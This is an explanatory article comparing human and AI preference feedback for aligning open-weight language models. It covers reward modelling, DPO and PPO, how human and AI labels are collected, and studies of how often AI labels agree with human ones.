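# AI feedback versus human feedback for aligning open-weight language models

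## How preference feedback aligns a chat model

Preference feedback is a judgement about which of two answers to the same request is better. Late in training, once a chat model can produce fluent text, developers use many of these judgements to steer it towards answers that people find helpful and away from harmful ones. The judgements can come from people or from another language model. The two approaches are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

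The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that other people can download them and train the model further. Meta's Llama models and those of the French company Mistral are well-known examples. The developer can still keep the training data private, including the preference labels.

### From base model to preference pairs

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: training the chat model on example answers, fitting a scoring model to preference labels, and then optimising the chat model against the scores.

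Alignment starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given the question "How do I descale a kettle?", a base model may answer it, but it may also continue with several more household questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, traced such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

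Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of this gap. Developers collect instructions with example answers and train the base model to reproduce the answers. Training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the example answer and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. But someone has to write every example, and the data contains only good answers, so it doesn't show which of the model's own mistakes matter most.

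Comparisons supply that missing information. The developer has the SFT model generate two or more answers to an instruction and asks a labeller which is better. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Four ranked answers yield six preference pairs and nine yield 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this part of the data produced several times as many pairs. The labels are purely relative, so if both answers in a pair are wrong, the label only shows which is less bad.

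In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert argues that comparisons work because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and extends the point to AI labellers. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) doubt that this holds for models. They argue that language models are often better at generating answers than at judging between them, and that a comparison can cost more than a new answer because the model has to read both candidates first. If they are right, one of the main reasons for collecting comparisons from people applies less when the labeller is a model.

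### Turning labels into a score

A collection of pairwise choices is not yet something a training algorithm can maximise. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

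If the two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and OpenAI's team shifted its scores so that the example answers the contractors wrote averaged 0.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually make one from the SFT model by replacing its last layer with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on the preference pairs by minimising

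$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose the answer with 1.2, and about 1.31 if the labeller chose the answer with 0.2. The larger loss pushes the two scores towards each other. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the labeller was a person.

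Giving each answer a single score is a strong simplification. If two labellers disagree because they want different things, the reward model can only treat the disagreement as noise around a shared preference. Reward models also predict labellers' choices imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The later training steps therefore optimise a rough approximation of the labellers' preferences.

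### Reward minus a penalty for drift

Training the chat model only to maximise reward works badly. The reward model has learned only from the kind of answers the SFT model writes, so its scores become unreliable for very different text. Optimisation tends to find text that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, higher scores go with worse answers, which is called over-optimisation.

The usual remedy is a penalty on the distance between the trained model and its starting point. Let $\pi$ be the policy, meaning the chat model in training seen as a probability distribution over answers, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the SFT model it started from. The objective is

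$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the answers the policy now gives. It is zero when the two models are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.23, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.97. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers the reward model scores accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

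The objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the SFT model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the only possible answers are two that the SFT model produces equally often, again with scores of 1.2 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, which is also how often labellers prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time.

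The same arithmetic applies to a labeller's quirks. If a labeller picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a score advantage of about 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy then gives the longer answer 88% of the time. A real training run may not reach the ideal policy, but the calculation shows why a small, consistent difference between human and AI labels could affect the trained model much more than its size suggests.

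### Three ways to use the labels

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The policy receives an instruction and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the score. It then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make answers that scored better than expected more likely, and repeats the process with the updated policy. InstructGPT's PPO training used about 31,000 prompts. Preference labels enter only through the reward model, so the policy can learn from answers that no labeller has seen. PPO is complex to run because the developer has to generate text throughout training and run several networks at once, including one that estimates the expected score.

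Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers and is too expensive to compute. It depends only on the instruction, however, and the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's score from the other's, so the term cancels. Write $s(y)$ for what remains: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer $y$ and the SFT model's. With $s$ in place of the reward, the reward-model loss becomes

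$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big].$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the SFT model, so $s$ is zero for both answers and the predicted preference is 0.5 for every pair. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The procedure needs a similar amount of compute to SFT, since it generates no text once the pairs exist.

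Best-of-$n$ selection leaves the policy unchanged. For each request, the model generates $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This avoids policy training but requires the model to generate extra answers every time.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of training method and preference data, starting from one open 13-billion-parameter model, and found that the data mattered more. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. But the datasets differed in their instructions and answers as well as in who labelled them, so the 8% is not an estimate of the effect of changing only the labeller.

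### From human to AI feedback

Learning a reward from human choices predates chat models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour in Atari games and simulated robot tasks and asked which was better. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach it new, complex behaviours. Other researchers then applied the method to language, at first mainly to summaries.

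In March 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to the broad mix of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described Anthropic's version in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. One set of conversations concerned helpfulness and another harmlessness. The team retrained the reward model and the policy on fresh labels roughly every week, so that people were always judging the current model's answers.

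*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic, introduced the term RLAIF in December 2022. It replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model that followed a short list of written principles. It kept human labels for helpfulness, so the first RLAIF system was a hybrid. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), from Google, went further and replaced human labels with AI labels for summarisation and for both helpful and harmless dialogue.

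RLHF and RLAIF are best understood as the same pipeline with different labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that an AI model does. Everything after the labelling step can stay the same. Some variants change more. In one, Lee and colleagues drop the reward model and have the labelling model score answers directly during training.

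The names RLHF and RLAIF can mislead, because many people use them even when the training algorithm is DPO, which involves no reinforcement learning loop. The contrast between human and AI feedback is also less sharp than it sounds. The Constitutional AI paper points out that even in RLHF, the reward during training comes from an AI model that has learned from people. In RLAIF, people still write the principles or instructions that the labelling model follows.

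### Why the labeller matters most to open-weight developers

Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that one human preference label in 2026 costs about 1 dollar or more, sometimes above 10 dollars, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than 1 cent. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-labelled preference data, has about 61,000 pairs in the version that Ivison and colleagues used. At Lambert's prices, human labels for that many pairs would cost from about 61,000 dollars to more than 610,000 dollars, and AI labels would cost less than about 610 dollars.

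A large company can afford the higher figure, but it may be the whole budget of a university group or small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model. Lambert describes a contract of about 500,000 dollars as small, with data delivered over about six weeks and much of the early data likely to be discarded. The default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which makes it hard for a project to release everything. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both its full human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

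Old public preference datasets can only partly replace new labels. Preference labels seem to work best when they are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, because different models make different mistakes. A developer who wants on-policy labels therefore needs new ones whenever the model changes much, which means running another batch of queries with an AI labeller or arranging another contract with human labellers.

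As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels as the reverse. The difference matters because more data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. Random errors average out over thousands of pairs, but if labels consistently favour, say, longer answers, the reward model can learn that preference. The rule is an informed practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, and "low-bias" can only be relative, since Lambert's own chapter on preference data warns of human labels that reward flattery and length. Large developers' spending shows that they still consider human preference data a competitive advantage, but they have published little that would let outsiders test that belief.

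### Three questions that often run together

Whether AI feedback can replace human feedback is really several questions, and an answer to one can leave the others open.

Researchers can measure how well AI labels match human labels without training a model, by giving the same pairs of responses to people and to an AI labeller and counting how often they agree. A high agreement rate is reassuring but does not settle how the trained model will behave. Disagreements on nearly tied pairs may do no harm, but a labeller that agrees with people on nine pairs in ten and always picks the more confident answer on the tenth could do quite a lot of harm.

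The only way to tell whether AI labels train models as well as human labels do is to train models on both. The cleanest experiment starts from one model and one set of preference pairs, changes only the source of the labels, and compares the resulting models. If the instructions, candidate answers or SFT data also differ, any of them could explain the result. Lee and colleagues reported comparable performance from the two sources on their summarisation and dialogue tasks.

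When finished models are compared, the result depends on the judge's preferences, whether the judge is a person or a language model. Sharma and colleagues used the same language model as labeller and judge, and stated that such a test measures how well a model adheres to the judge's preferences. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the models trained on their labels became evasive. For the Constitutional AI comparison, Anthropic told a later group of crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which was the behaviour the team had set out to produce with AI labels. Those crowdworkers preferred the model trained on AI labels, but part of its lead may come from this change in what counted as a good reply.

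## How human and AI preference labels are collected

In Anthropic's comparison, a new instruction to the crowdworkers changed which replies they preferred. Preference labels also depend on who the labellers are, which answers they see, what scale they use and which labels the developer discards. Human and AI labelling usually differ in several of these respects, so a gap between a model trained on human labels and one trained on AI labels may have little to do with whether the labeller was a person.

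### Recruiting and screening people

Developers usually buy human labels from a specialist company such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages the labellers. According to Lambert, these vendors cannot meet all the demand and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a small or new team may struggle to get data quickly. The developer and the vendor then agree on detailed written guidelines, which outsiders rarely see. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* cites OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT as one of the first public examples. OpenAI later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy.

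NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best open examples of human preference data. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes how annotators for the first dataset took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. At least two people then reviewed each annotation.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used specialists for part of the work. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for the multilingual part. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. About 57% of the labellers for general instructions were in the United States, but for code, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

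These labellers were allowed to search the web to check facts but not to use language models, and the vendors took steps to enforce the ban. Without such a ban, a dataset of "human" labels could contain many AI judgements.

### Comparing two answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a labeller reads an instruction and two answers, and first rates each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a helpfulness rating of 4 means the answer fully matches the spirit of the request, and 0 means it misses the point completely.

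The labeller then compares the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and writes a short justification. The scale has no zero because NVIDIA's team wanted labellers to look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. Labellers have a separate option for pairs in which both answers are too bad to compare. Anthropic's early eight-point scale also ruled out ties, while the public comparison site Arena allows them.

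Comparisons pick up differences that ratings miss. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the labellers still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A developer who collects only ratings and later turns them into preference pairs loses some of this information.

Under the guidelines, labellers consider four things in order: whether the answer follows the instruction, whether it is correct, how well it is formatted and how clear it is. In one example, the user wants a list of four items lettered in lower case, starting from D. One answer uses capital letters and also gets some facts about respiration wrong, so the other is "much better". If two answers are otherwise equal, labellers should choose the shorter one. This last rule could matter a great deal in a comparison with AI feedback, because if the AI labeller has no such rule, the experiment changes the guidelines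 as well as the labeller.

### Filtering out disagreement

Three to five people labelled each pair of responses in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the pair if these differed by more than two points. For example, they would drop a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three labels (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. For the other pairs, they averaged the three labels and rounded the result. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as one labelled −1, −1 and 1, because these have no preferred response to train on. This left 7,118 pairs.

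Filtering greatly increased measured agreement. The team used a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the team removed outliers and disputed pairs, and 0.878 after it also removed pairs that averaged zero. The last figure describes the easier pairs that remained, so it is a poor guide to how often people agree on an arbitrary pair. Filtering also removes cases in which people have good reasons to want different answers.

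HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same basic method on a larger scale, with 40,476 pairs. Of these, 46% concern general requests, 22% code, 20% languages other than English and 12% science and mathematics. Labellers skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe material beforehand. The dataset therefore offers little guidance on how a model should respond to dangerous requests.

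The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale AI's labellers, who handled everything except the multilingual part, tended to express clear preferences, while the labellers who handled that part, from the translation company Translated, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their labellers differently, or that the multilingual instructions may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike.

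### Weekly batches

Vendors deliver human labels in batches, which arrive weekly under the six-week, $500,000 contract that Lambert describes. The developer checks the early batches, trains on them and asks for changes to the guidelines or to how annotators apply them. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the data improving its model.

The developer needs working training and evaluation software before the first batch of labels arrives, or it can't tell the vendor what to change. Vendors book labellers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so a developer that discovers a problem with its model can't easily postpone the work and may have to keep buying labels for that model's answers.

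### Comparing answers against a written principle

Constitutional AI, the first of the AI methods, starts by having a model revise its own answers. Bai and colleagues gave a helpful model requests designed to elicit harmful answers. The model answered each request, criticised its answer against a written principle and rewrote it. It did four rounds of revision, with principles drawn at random. The team then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

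The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful request. A separate language model, the labeller, received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). Under one principle, the labeller had to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The team wrote 16 such principles and drew one at random for each comparison. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

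The labeller did not have to commit to one answer. The team read off the probabilities it assigned to (A) and (B) and used them as a soft label, such as 0.7 and 0.3. If $p$ is the labeller's probability for the first answer and $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's, the reward-model loss for the pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so the more confident the label, the further apart training pushes the scores. When $p$ is 1, the loss is the ordinary one for a pair with a definite winner.

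In a variant of the method, the labeller reasoned in writing before choosing. It had usually settled on an answer by the end, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and overstated its certainty. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which didn't change the labeller's verdicts. Under the formula above, a label of 0.98 corresponds to a score difference of about 3.9, but a label of 0.6 corresponds to only about 0.4. The team found that models trained without the limit gave more extreme answers.

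### Reading a label from the tokens "1" and "2"

Lee and colleagues used a similar method without a constitution. Their prompt explained the task, either with a simple question about which answer is better or with a longer text resembling the guidelines for human labellers. It then presented a text with two candidate answers and ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities that the next token would be "1" or "2" and rescaled them to add up to 1.

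An AI labeller's choice can depend on the order of the answers. When the team swapped the two candidate summaries, its largest labeller, a version of Google's PaLM 2, chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, compared with 56% for the smallest version. In those cases, the largest mostly favoured the first summary and the smallest favoured the second.

To reduce this bias, the team ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, so that contradictory judgements would produce weak labels instead of confident errors. If the labeller gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, the final label is 0.6 for A. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the labeller prefers whichever summary comes first, and the final label is 0.5, which favours neither summary.

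People may have a milder form of the same bias. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

Lee and colleagues also tried having the labeller write out its reasoning before choosing a summary. In the first call, it wrote an assessment of the two summaries' coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then added this assessment to the prompt for a second call and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. Doing this for both orders of the summaries takes four calls per label, which is still far less work than having several people read the same pair.

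### Scoring four answers at once

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings and derived comparisons from them. It took nearly 64,000 instructions from six public datasets and drew four models at random to answer each one. The pool of 17 models included GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, many Llama-based models and several unrelated open ones. It contained models of different sizes from the same family so that a family's writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. The team also added a randomly chosen principle, such as admitting uncertainty, to each model's prompt to make the answers more varied.

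GPT-4 then scored all four answers together, which gave it a common standard for comparing them. It gave each answer separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses the right degree of confidence) and helpfulness. Each quality had a written scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 had to justify every score. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

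Take the instruction "Explain in three short steps how to descale a kettle." The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three short, correct steps | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B: correct and thorough, but seven steps | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.50 |
| C: three short steps that use only cold water | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 |
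| D: vague advice to buy a cleaning product | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |

Four answers can form six pairs. Here A beats B, C and D, and B beats C and D. C and D have the same average, so that pair has no winner and five remain. Six pairs per instruction would make 383,802 pairs across the real dataset, but Cui and colleagues report 340,025. Ties like this one probably explain most of the difference.

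Their reward-model training also uses the size of each gap in average scores. They subtract a margin $m$, which is larger for larger gaps, from the difference in rewards, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$. The reward model therefore has to separate A from C by more than A from B.

A later version of the dataset keeps only one pair per instruction. According to Wang and colleagues, the best answer is labeled preferred, and one of the other three, chosen at random, is labeled rejected. In the kettle example, two of the three possible pairs would compare A with a clearly bad answer, and only one would teach the model to respect the three-step limit.

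The choice to average the scores treats all four qualities as equally important. B ignores an explicit part of the instruction but scores only 0.25 below A, and the two would tie if A's helpfulness score were one point lower. NVIDIA's guidelines put following the instruction first, so a careful human labeller using them would probably call A clearly better. The two labels would then differ even if GPT-4 and the person identified the same strengths and weaknesses in the answers.

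AI and human labellers may also differ in how they treat length. In one real example, a user asked about the best time to take vitamin D, and GPT-4 rated four answers for instruction-following. It gave a 3 to the shortest, a 4 to one it had written itself and a 5 to each of the two longest, and said the lower-scoring answers lacked detail. A single case can't establish that GPT-4 favours longer answers, but NVIDIA's tie-breaking rule does push human labellers towards shorter ones.

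Human and AI labels also differ legally for developers who want to release or sell a model. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict the commercial use of labels from GPT-4. NVIDIA published its human labels under a licence that permits commercial use.

### Scoring answers directly during training

Direct scoring does without a reward model. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the labeller rates each of the policy's answers from 1 to 10 while training is under way. The score is the average over all ten ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller assigns to each:

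$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the labeller gives a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9, the score is the weighted average, 7.7. The team rescaled scores to between −1 and 1, so 7.7 becomes about 0.49 if the rescaling is linear. The weighted average can distinguish two answers that would both get a 7 if the labeller gave only a single rating. However, a large model has to read every answer the policy writes during training, whereas a reward model can be much smaller.

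A single scale for all requests is rather vague, since a good poem and a good proof have little in common. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes how developers turned in late 2024 and 2025 to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular instruction. They wanted to extend a type of reinforcement learning that already worked for mathematics and code, where software can check the answer. Rubrics allow a similar, though less exact, check when a request has no single correct answer.

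A language model usually writes the rubric. In one published template for science questions, the model receives the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Most criteria have a weight from 1 to 5, and those describing common mistakes have a weight of −1 or −2. During training, another model grades each answer against the criteria.

A rubric for the kettle might give 5 points for exactly three steps, 5 for using vinegar or another suitable acid, and 3 for telling the user to rinse the kettle. If the reward is the share of points earned, A gets 13 out of 13. B, which has seven steps but is otherwise correct, gets 8 out of 13, or about 0.62. The rubric separates the two much more clearly than the averages in the table did, because whoever wrote it, a person or a model, decided in advance that the number of steps mattered. Much of the judgement now goes into writing the criteria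 instead of comparing answers, and an error in the criteria will affect every answer to that instruction.

### Labelling the current model's answers

HelpSteer3-Preference and UltraFeedback are off-policy for most developers who use them, because each takes its answers from a pool of 17 models that is unlikely to include the one they are training. But in Constitutional AI, the model that wrote the answer pairs was also the starting point for reinforcement learning.

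Even that match does not last, because training changes the policy's answers. Lee and colleagues call a reward model "stale" when its training data no longer resembles those answers. The remedy is to keep labelling the current policy's answers, as Anthropic did in its earlier work with crowdworkers.

Each round of human labelling requires scheduling and quality control again, though large companies manage it. Lambert mentions that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. An AI labeller can start on the new answers as soon as the model generates them. Changing the criteria is also easier with AI labellers. Bai and colleagues gave this as one reason for developing Constitutional AI, since a team can edit a principle and relabel its data without training people to follow new guidelines.

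Direct scoring keeps labels the most up to date, because the labeller always sees the policy's latest answers. A rubric can also be reused as the policy changes, because its criteria are tied to the instruction and not to a particular pair of answers.

Fresh answers do not remove a labeller's bias, however. A labeller that overrates long answers will favour the longest ones again in every round.

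## Agreement studies: how often AI labels match human judgements

Agreement studies are one way to look for biases in AI labels. In the best-known studies, from 2023 and 2024, AI labellers agreed with people about 60% to 78% of the time. People agree with one another at similar rates, so an AI labeller can fall well short of 100% and still agree with a person about as often as a second person would.

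### The early studies

Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels on 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and 100 from each of three chat test sets. Three students judged every pair and could call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time, depending on which two were compared. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time. Agreement was lower on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code. An expert worked out the correct answers for these tasks, and the results were close to the students' verdicts, which suggests that the mistakes were GPT-4's.

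*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator for testing training methods without paying for human labels each time. It has 13 simulated annotators, each a different combination of model and prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. As a group, they agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. A crowdworker whose vote was not counted in that majority agreed with it 66% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. The crowdworkers could mark a preference as slight but could not call a tie.

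The team chose these crowdworkers from 34 applicants, keeping the 16 who agreed most with its own judgements. It later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which probably raised the measured agreement a little.

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) compared the preferences of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, with those of two crowdworkers, who could answer "equal". On summaries of Reddit posts, the model agreed with people 63% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. On replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the model agreed with people 72% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (70.1%). The human labels covered 2,000 comparisons in all.

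Lee and colleagues reported the highest of the early figures. Their largest labeller matched human choices between summaries 78.0% of the time, compared with an earlier estimate of 73% to 77% for agreement between people on this data. But they used only pairs on which the human labeller had been highly confident, which made the task easier. Their smallest labeller reached 62.7% on summaries. On dialogue, the largest labeller's best results were 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt lowered the largest labeller's agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

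### Ties, chance and majority votes

The studies count agreement in different ways, so their percentages aren't a reliable way to rank these labellers. Suppose a person and a model judge 100 pairs of answers. They choose the same answer on 50 pairs and opposite answers on 10. Both call a tie on 5, and only one calls a tie on the other 35. Their agreement is 55% if all pairs are counted, but about 83% if every pair that either of them called a tie is excluded.

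| Counting rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, with a tie as a third verdict | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| Half credit when only one of them calls a tie | 55 + 17.5 of 100 | 72.5% |
| Only pairs on which both pick a side | 50 of 60 | 83% |
| Anything except opposite choices | 90 of 100 | 90% |

Researchers use all four rules. Cui and colleagues counted exact matches. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gave half credit and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the majority of three people on 60.5% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports both exact matches and how often judges did not contradict each other, for 150 comparisons of research ideas. Claude Opus 4.8 matched people exactly 65.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 63.7%, while people matched each other only 44.0% of the time. Most of the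 disagreements were over whether either idea was better, so the rates of not contradicting people were much higher, at 92.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 90.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.0% for other people.

Papers have cited the same study in support of different agreement rates. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, for agreement above 80%. Cui and colleagues say their figure of 59.7% matches the same study. The MT-Bench researchers reported agreement both with and without ties.

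The number of possible verdicts also changes how much agreement chance alone produces. Two labellers guessing at random would agree on half of all pairs if they had to pick a side, but on only a third if they could also call a tie and used all three verdicts equally often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

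GPT-4's 59.7% agreement in Cui and colleagues' study is further above chance than the 65% in AlpacaFarm. Corrected for these chance levels, agreement is about 0.40 in the first study and 0.30 in the second.

Chance agreement also rises when the AI and the human labellers both favour the same kind of answer most of the time. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of a 100-item sample, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%. Their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5 Thinking and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the two models differed much more in agreement beyond chance than their raw percentages suggest.

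Comparing a labeller with a majority vote instead of one person also raises agreement, because the vote cancels some individual errors. If each person independently picks the more popular of two answers 75% of the time, two people agree on 62.5% of pairs, and one person agrees with the majority of three others on 67%. A labeller that always picked the more popular answer would match that majority on 84% of pairs, which is the highest agreement any labeller could expect in this example.

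Cui and colleagues took GPT-4's rise in agreement from 59.7% to 68.6% as a sign that it reflects collective preferences better than individual ones, but one would expect some rise from any reasonably good labeller. The students agreed with the majority of the other judges 60.3% to 63.3% of the time, but those judges included GPT-4, so the students' figures are not quite comparable with its 68.6%.

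He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, offer a fairer baseline. They compare each person with the pooled rating of everyone else on the panel, and the model with the pooled human rating. They used three sets of human ratings of software texts, such as code summaries and the messages programmers write to explain a change. Overall, the best AI judges from the original studies fell below the human baseline. On items where people disagreed, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to do better than people at judging whether a summary was adequate. The team then put a person in the model's place and got the same apparent advantage. Selecting items because the panel disagrees on them lowers the panel members' scores but not an outsider's.

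### Results with newer models

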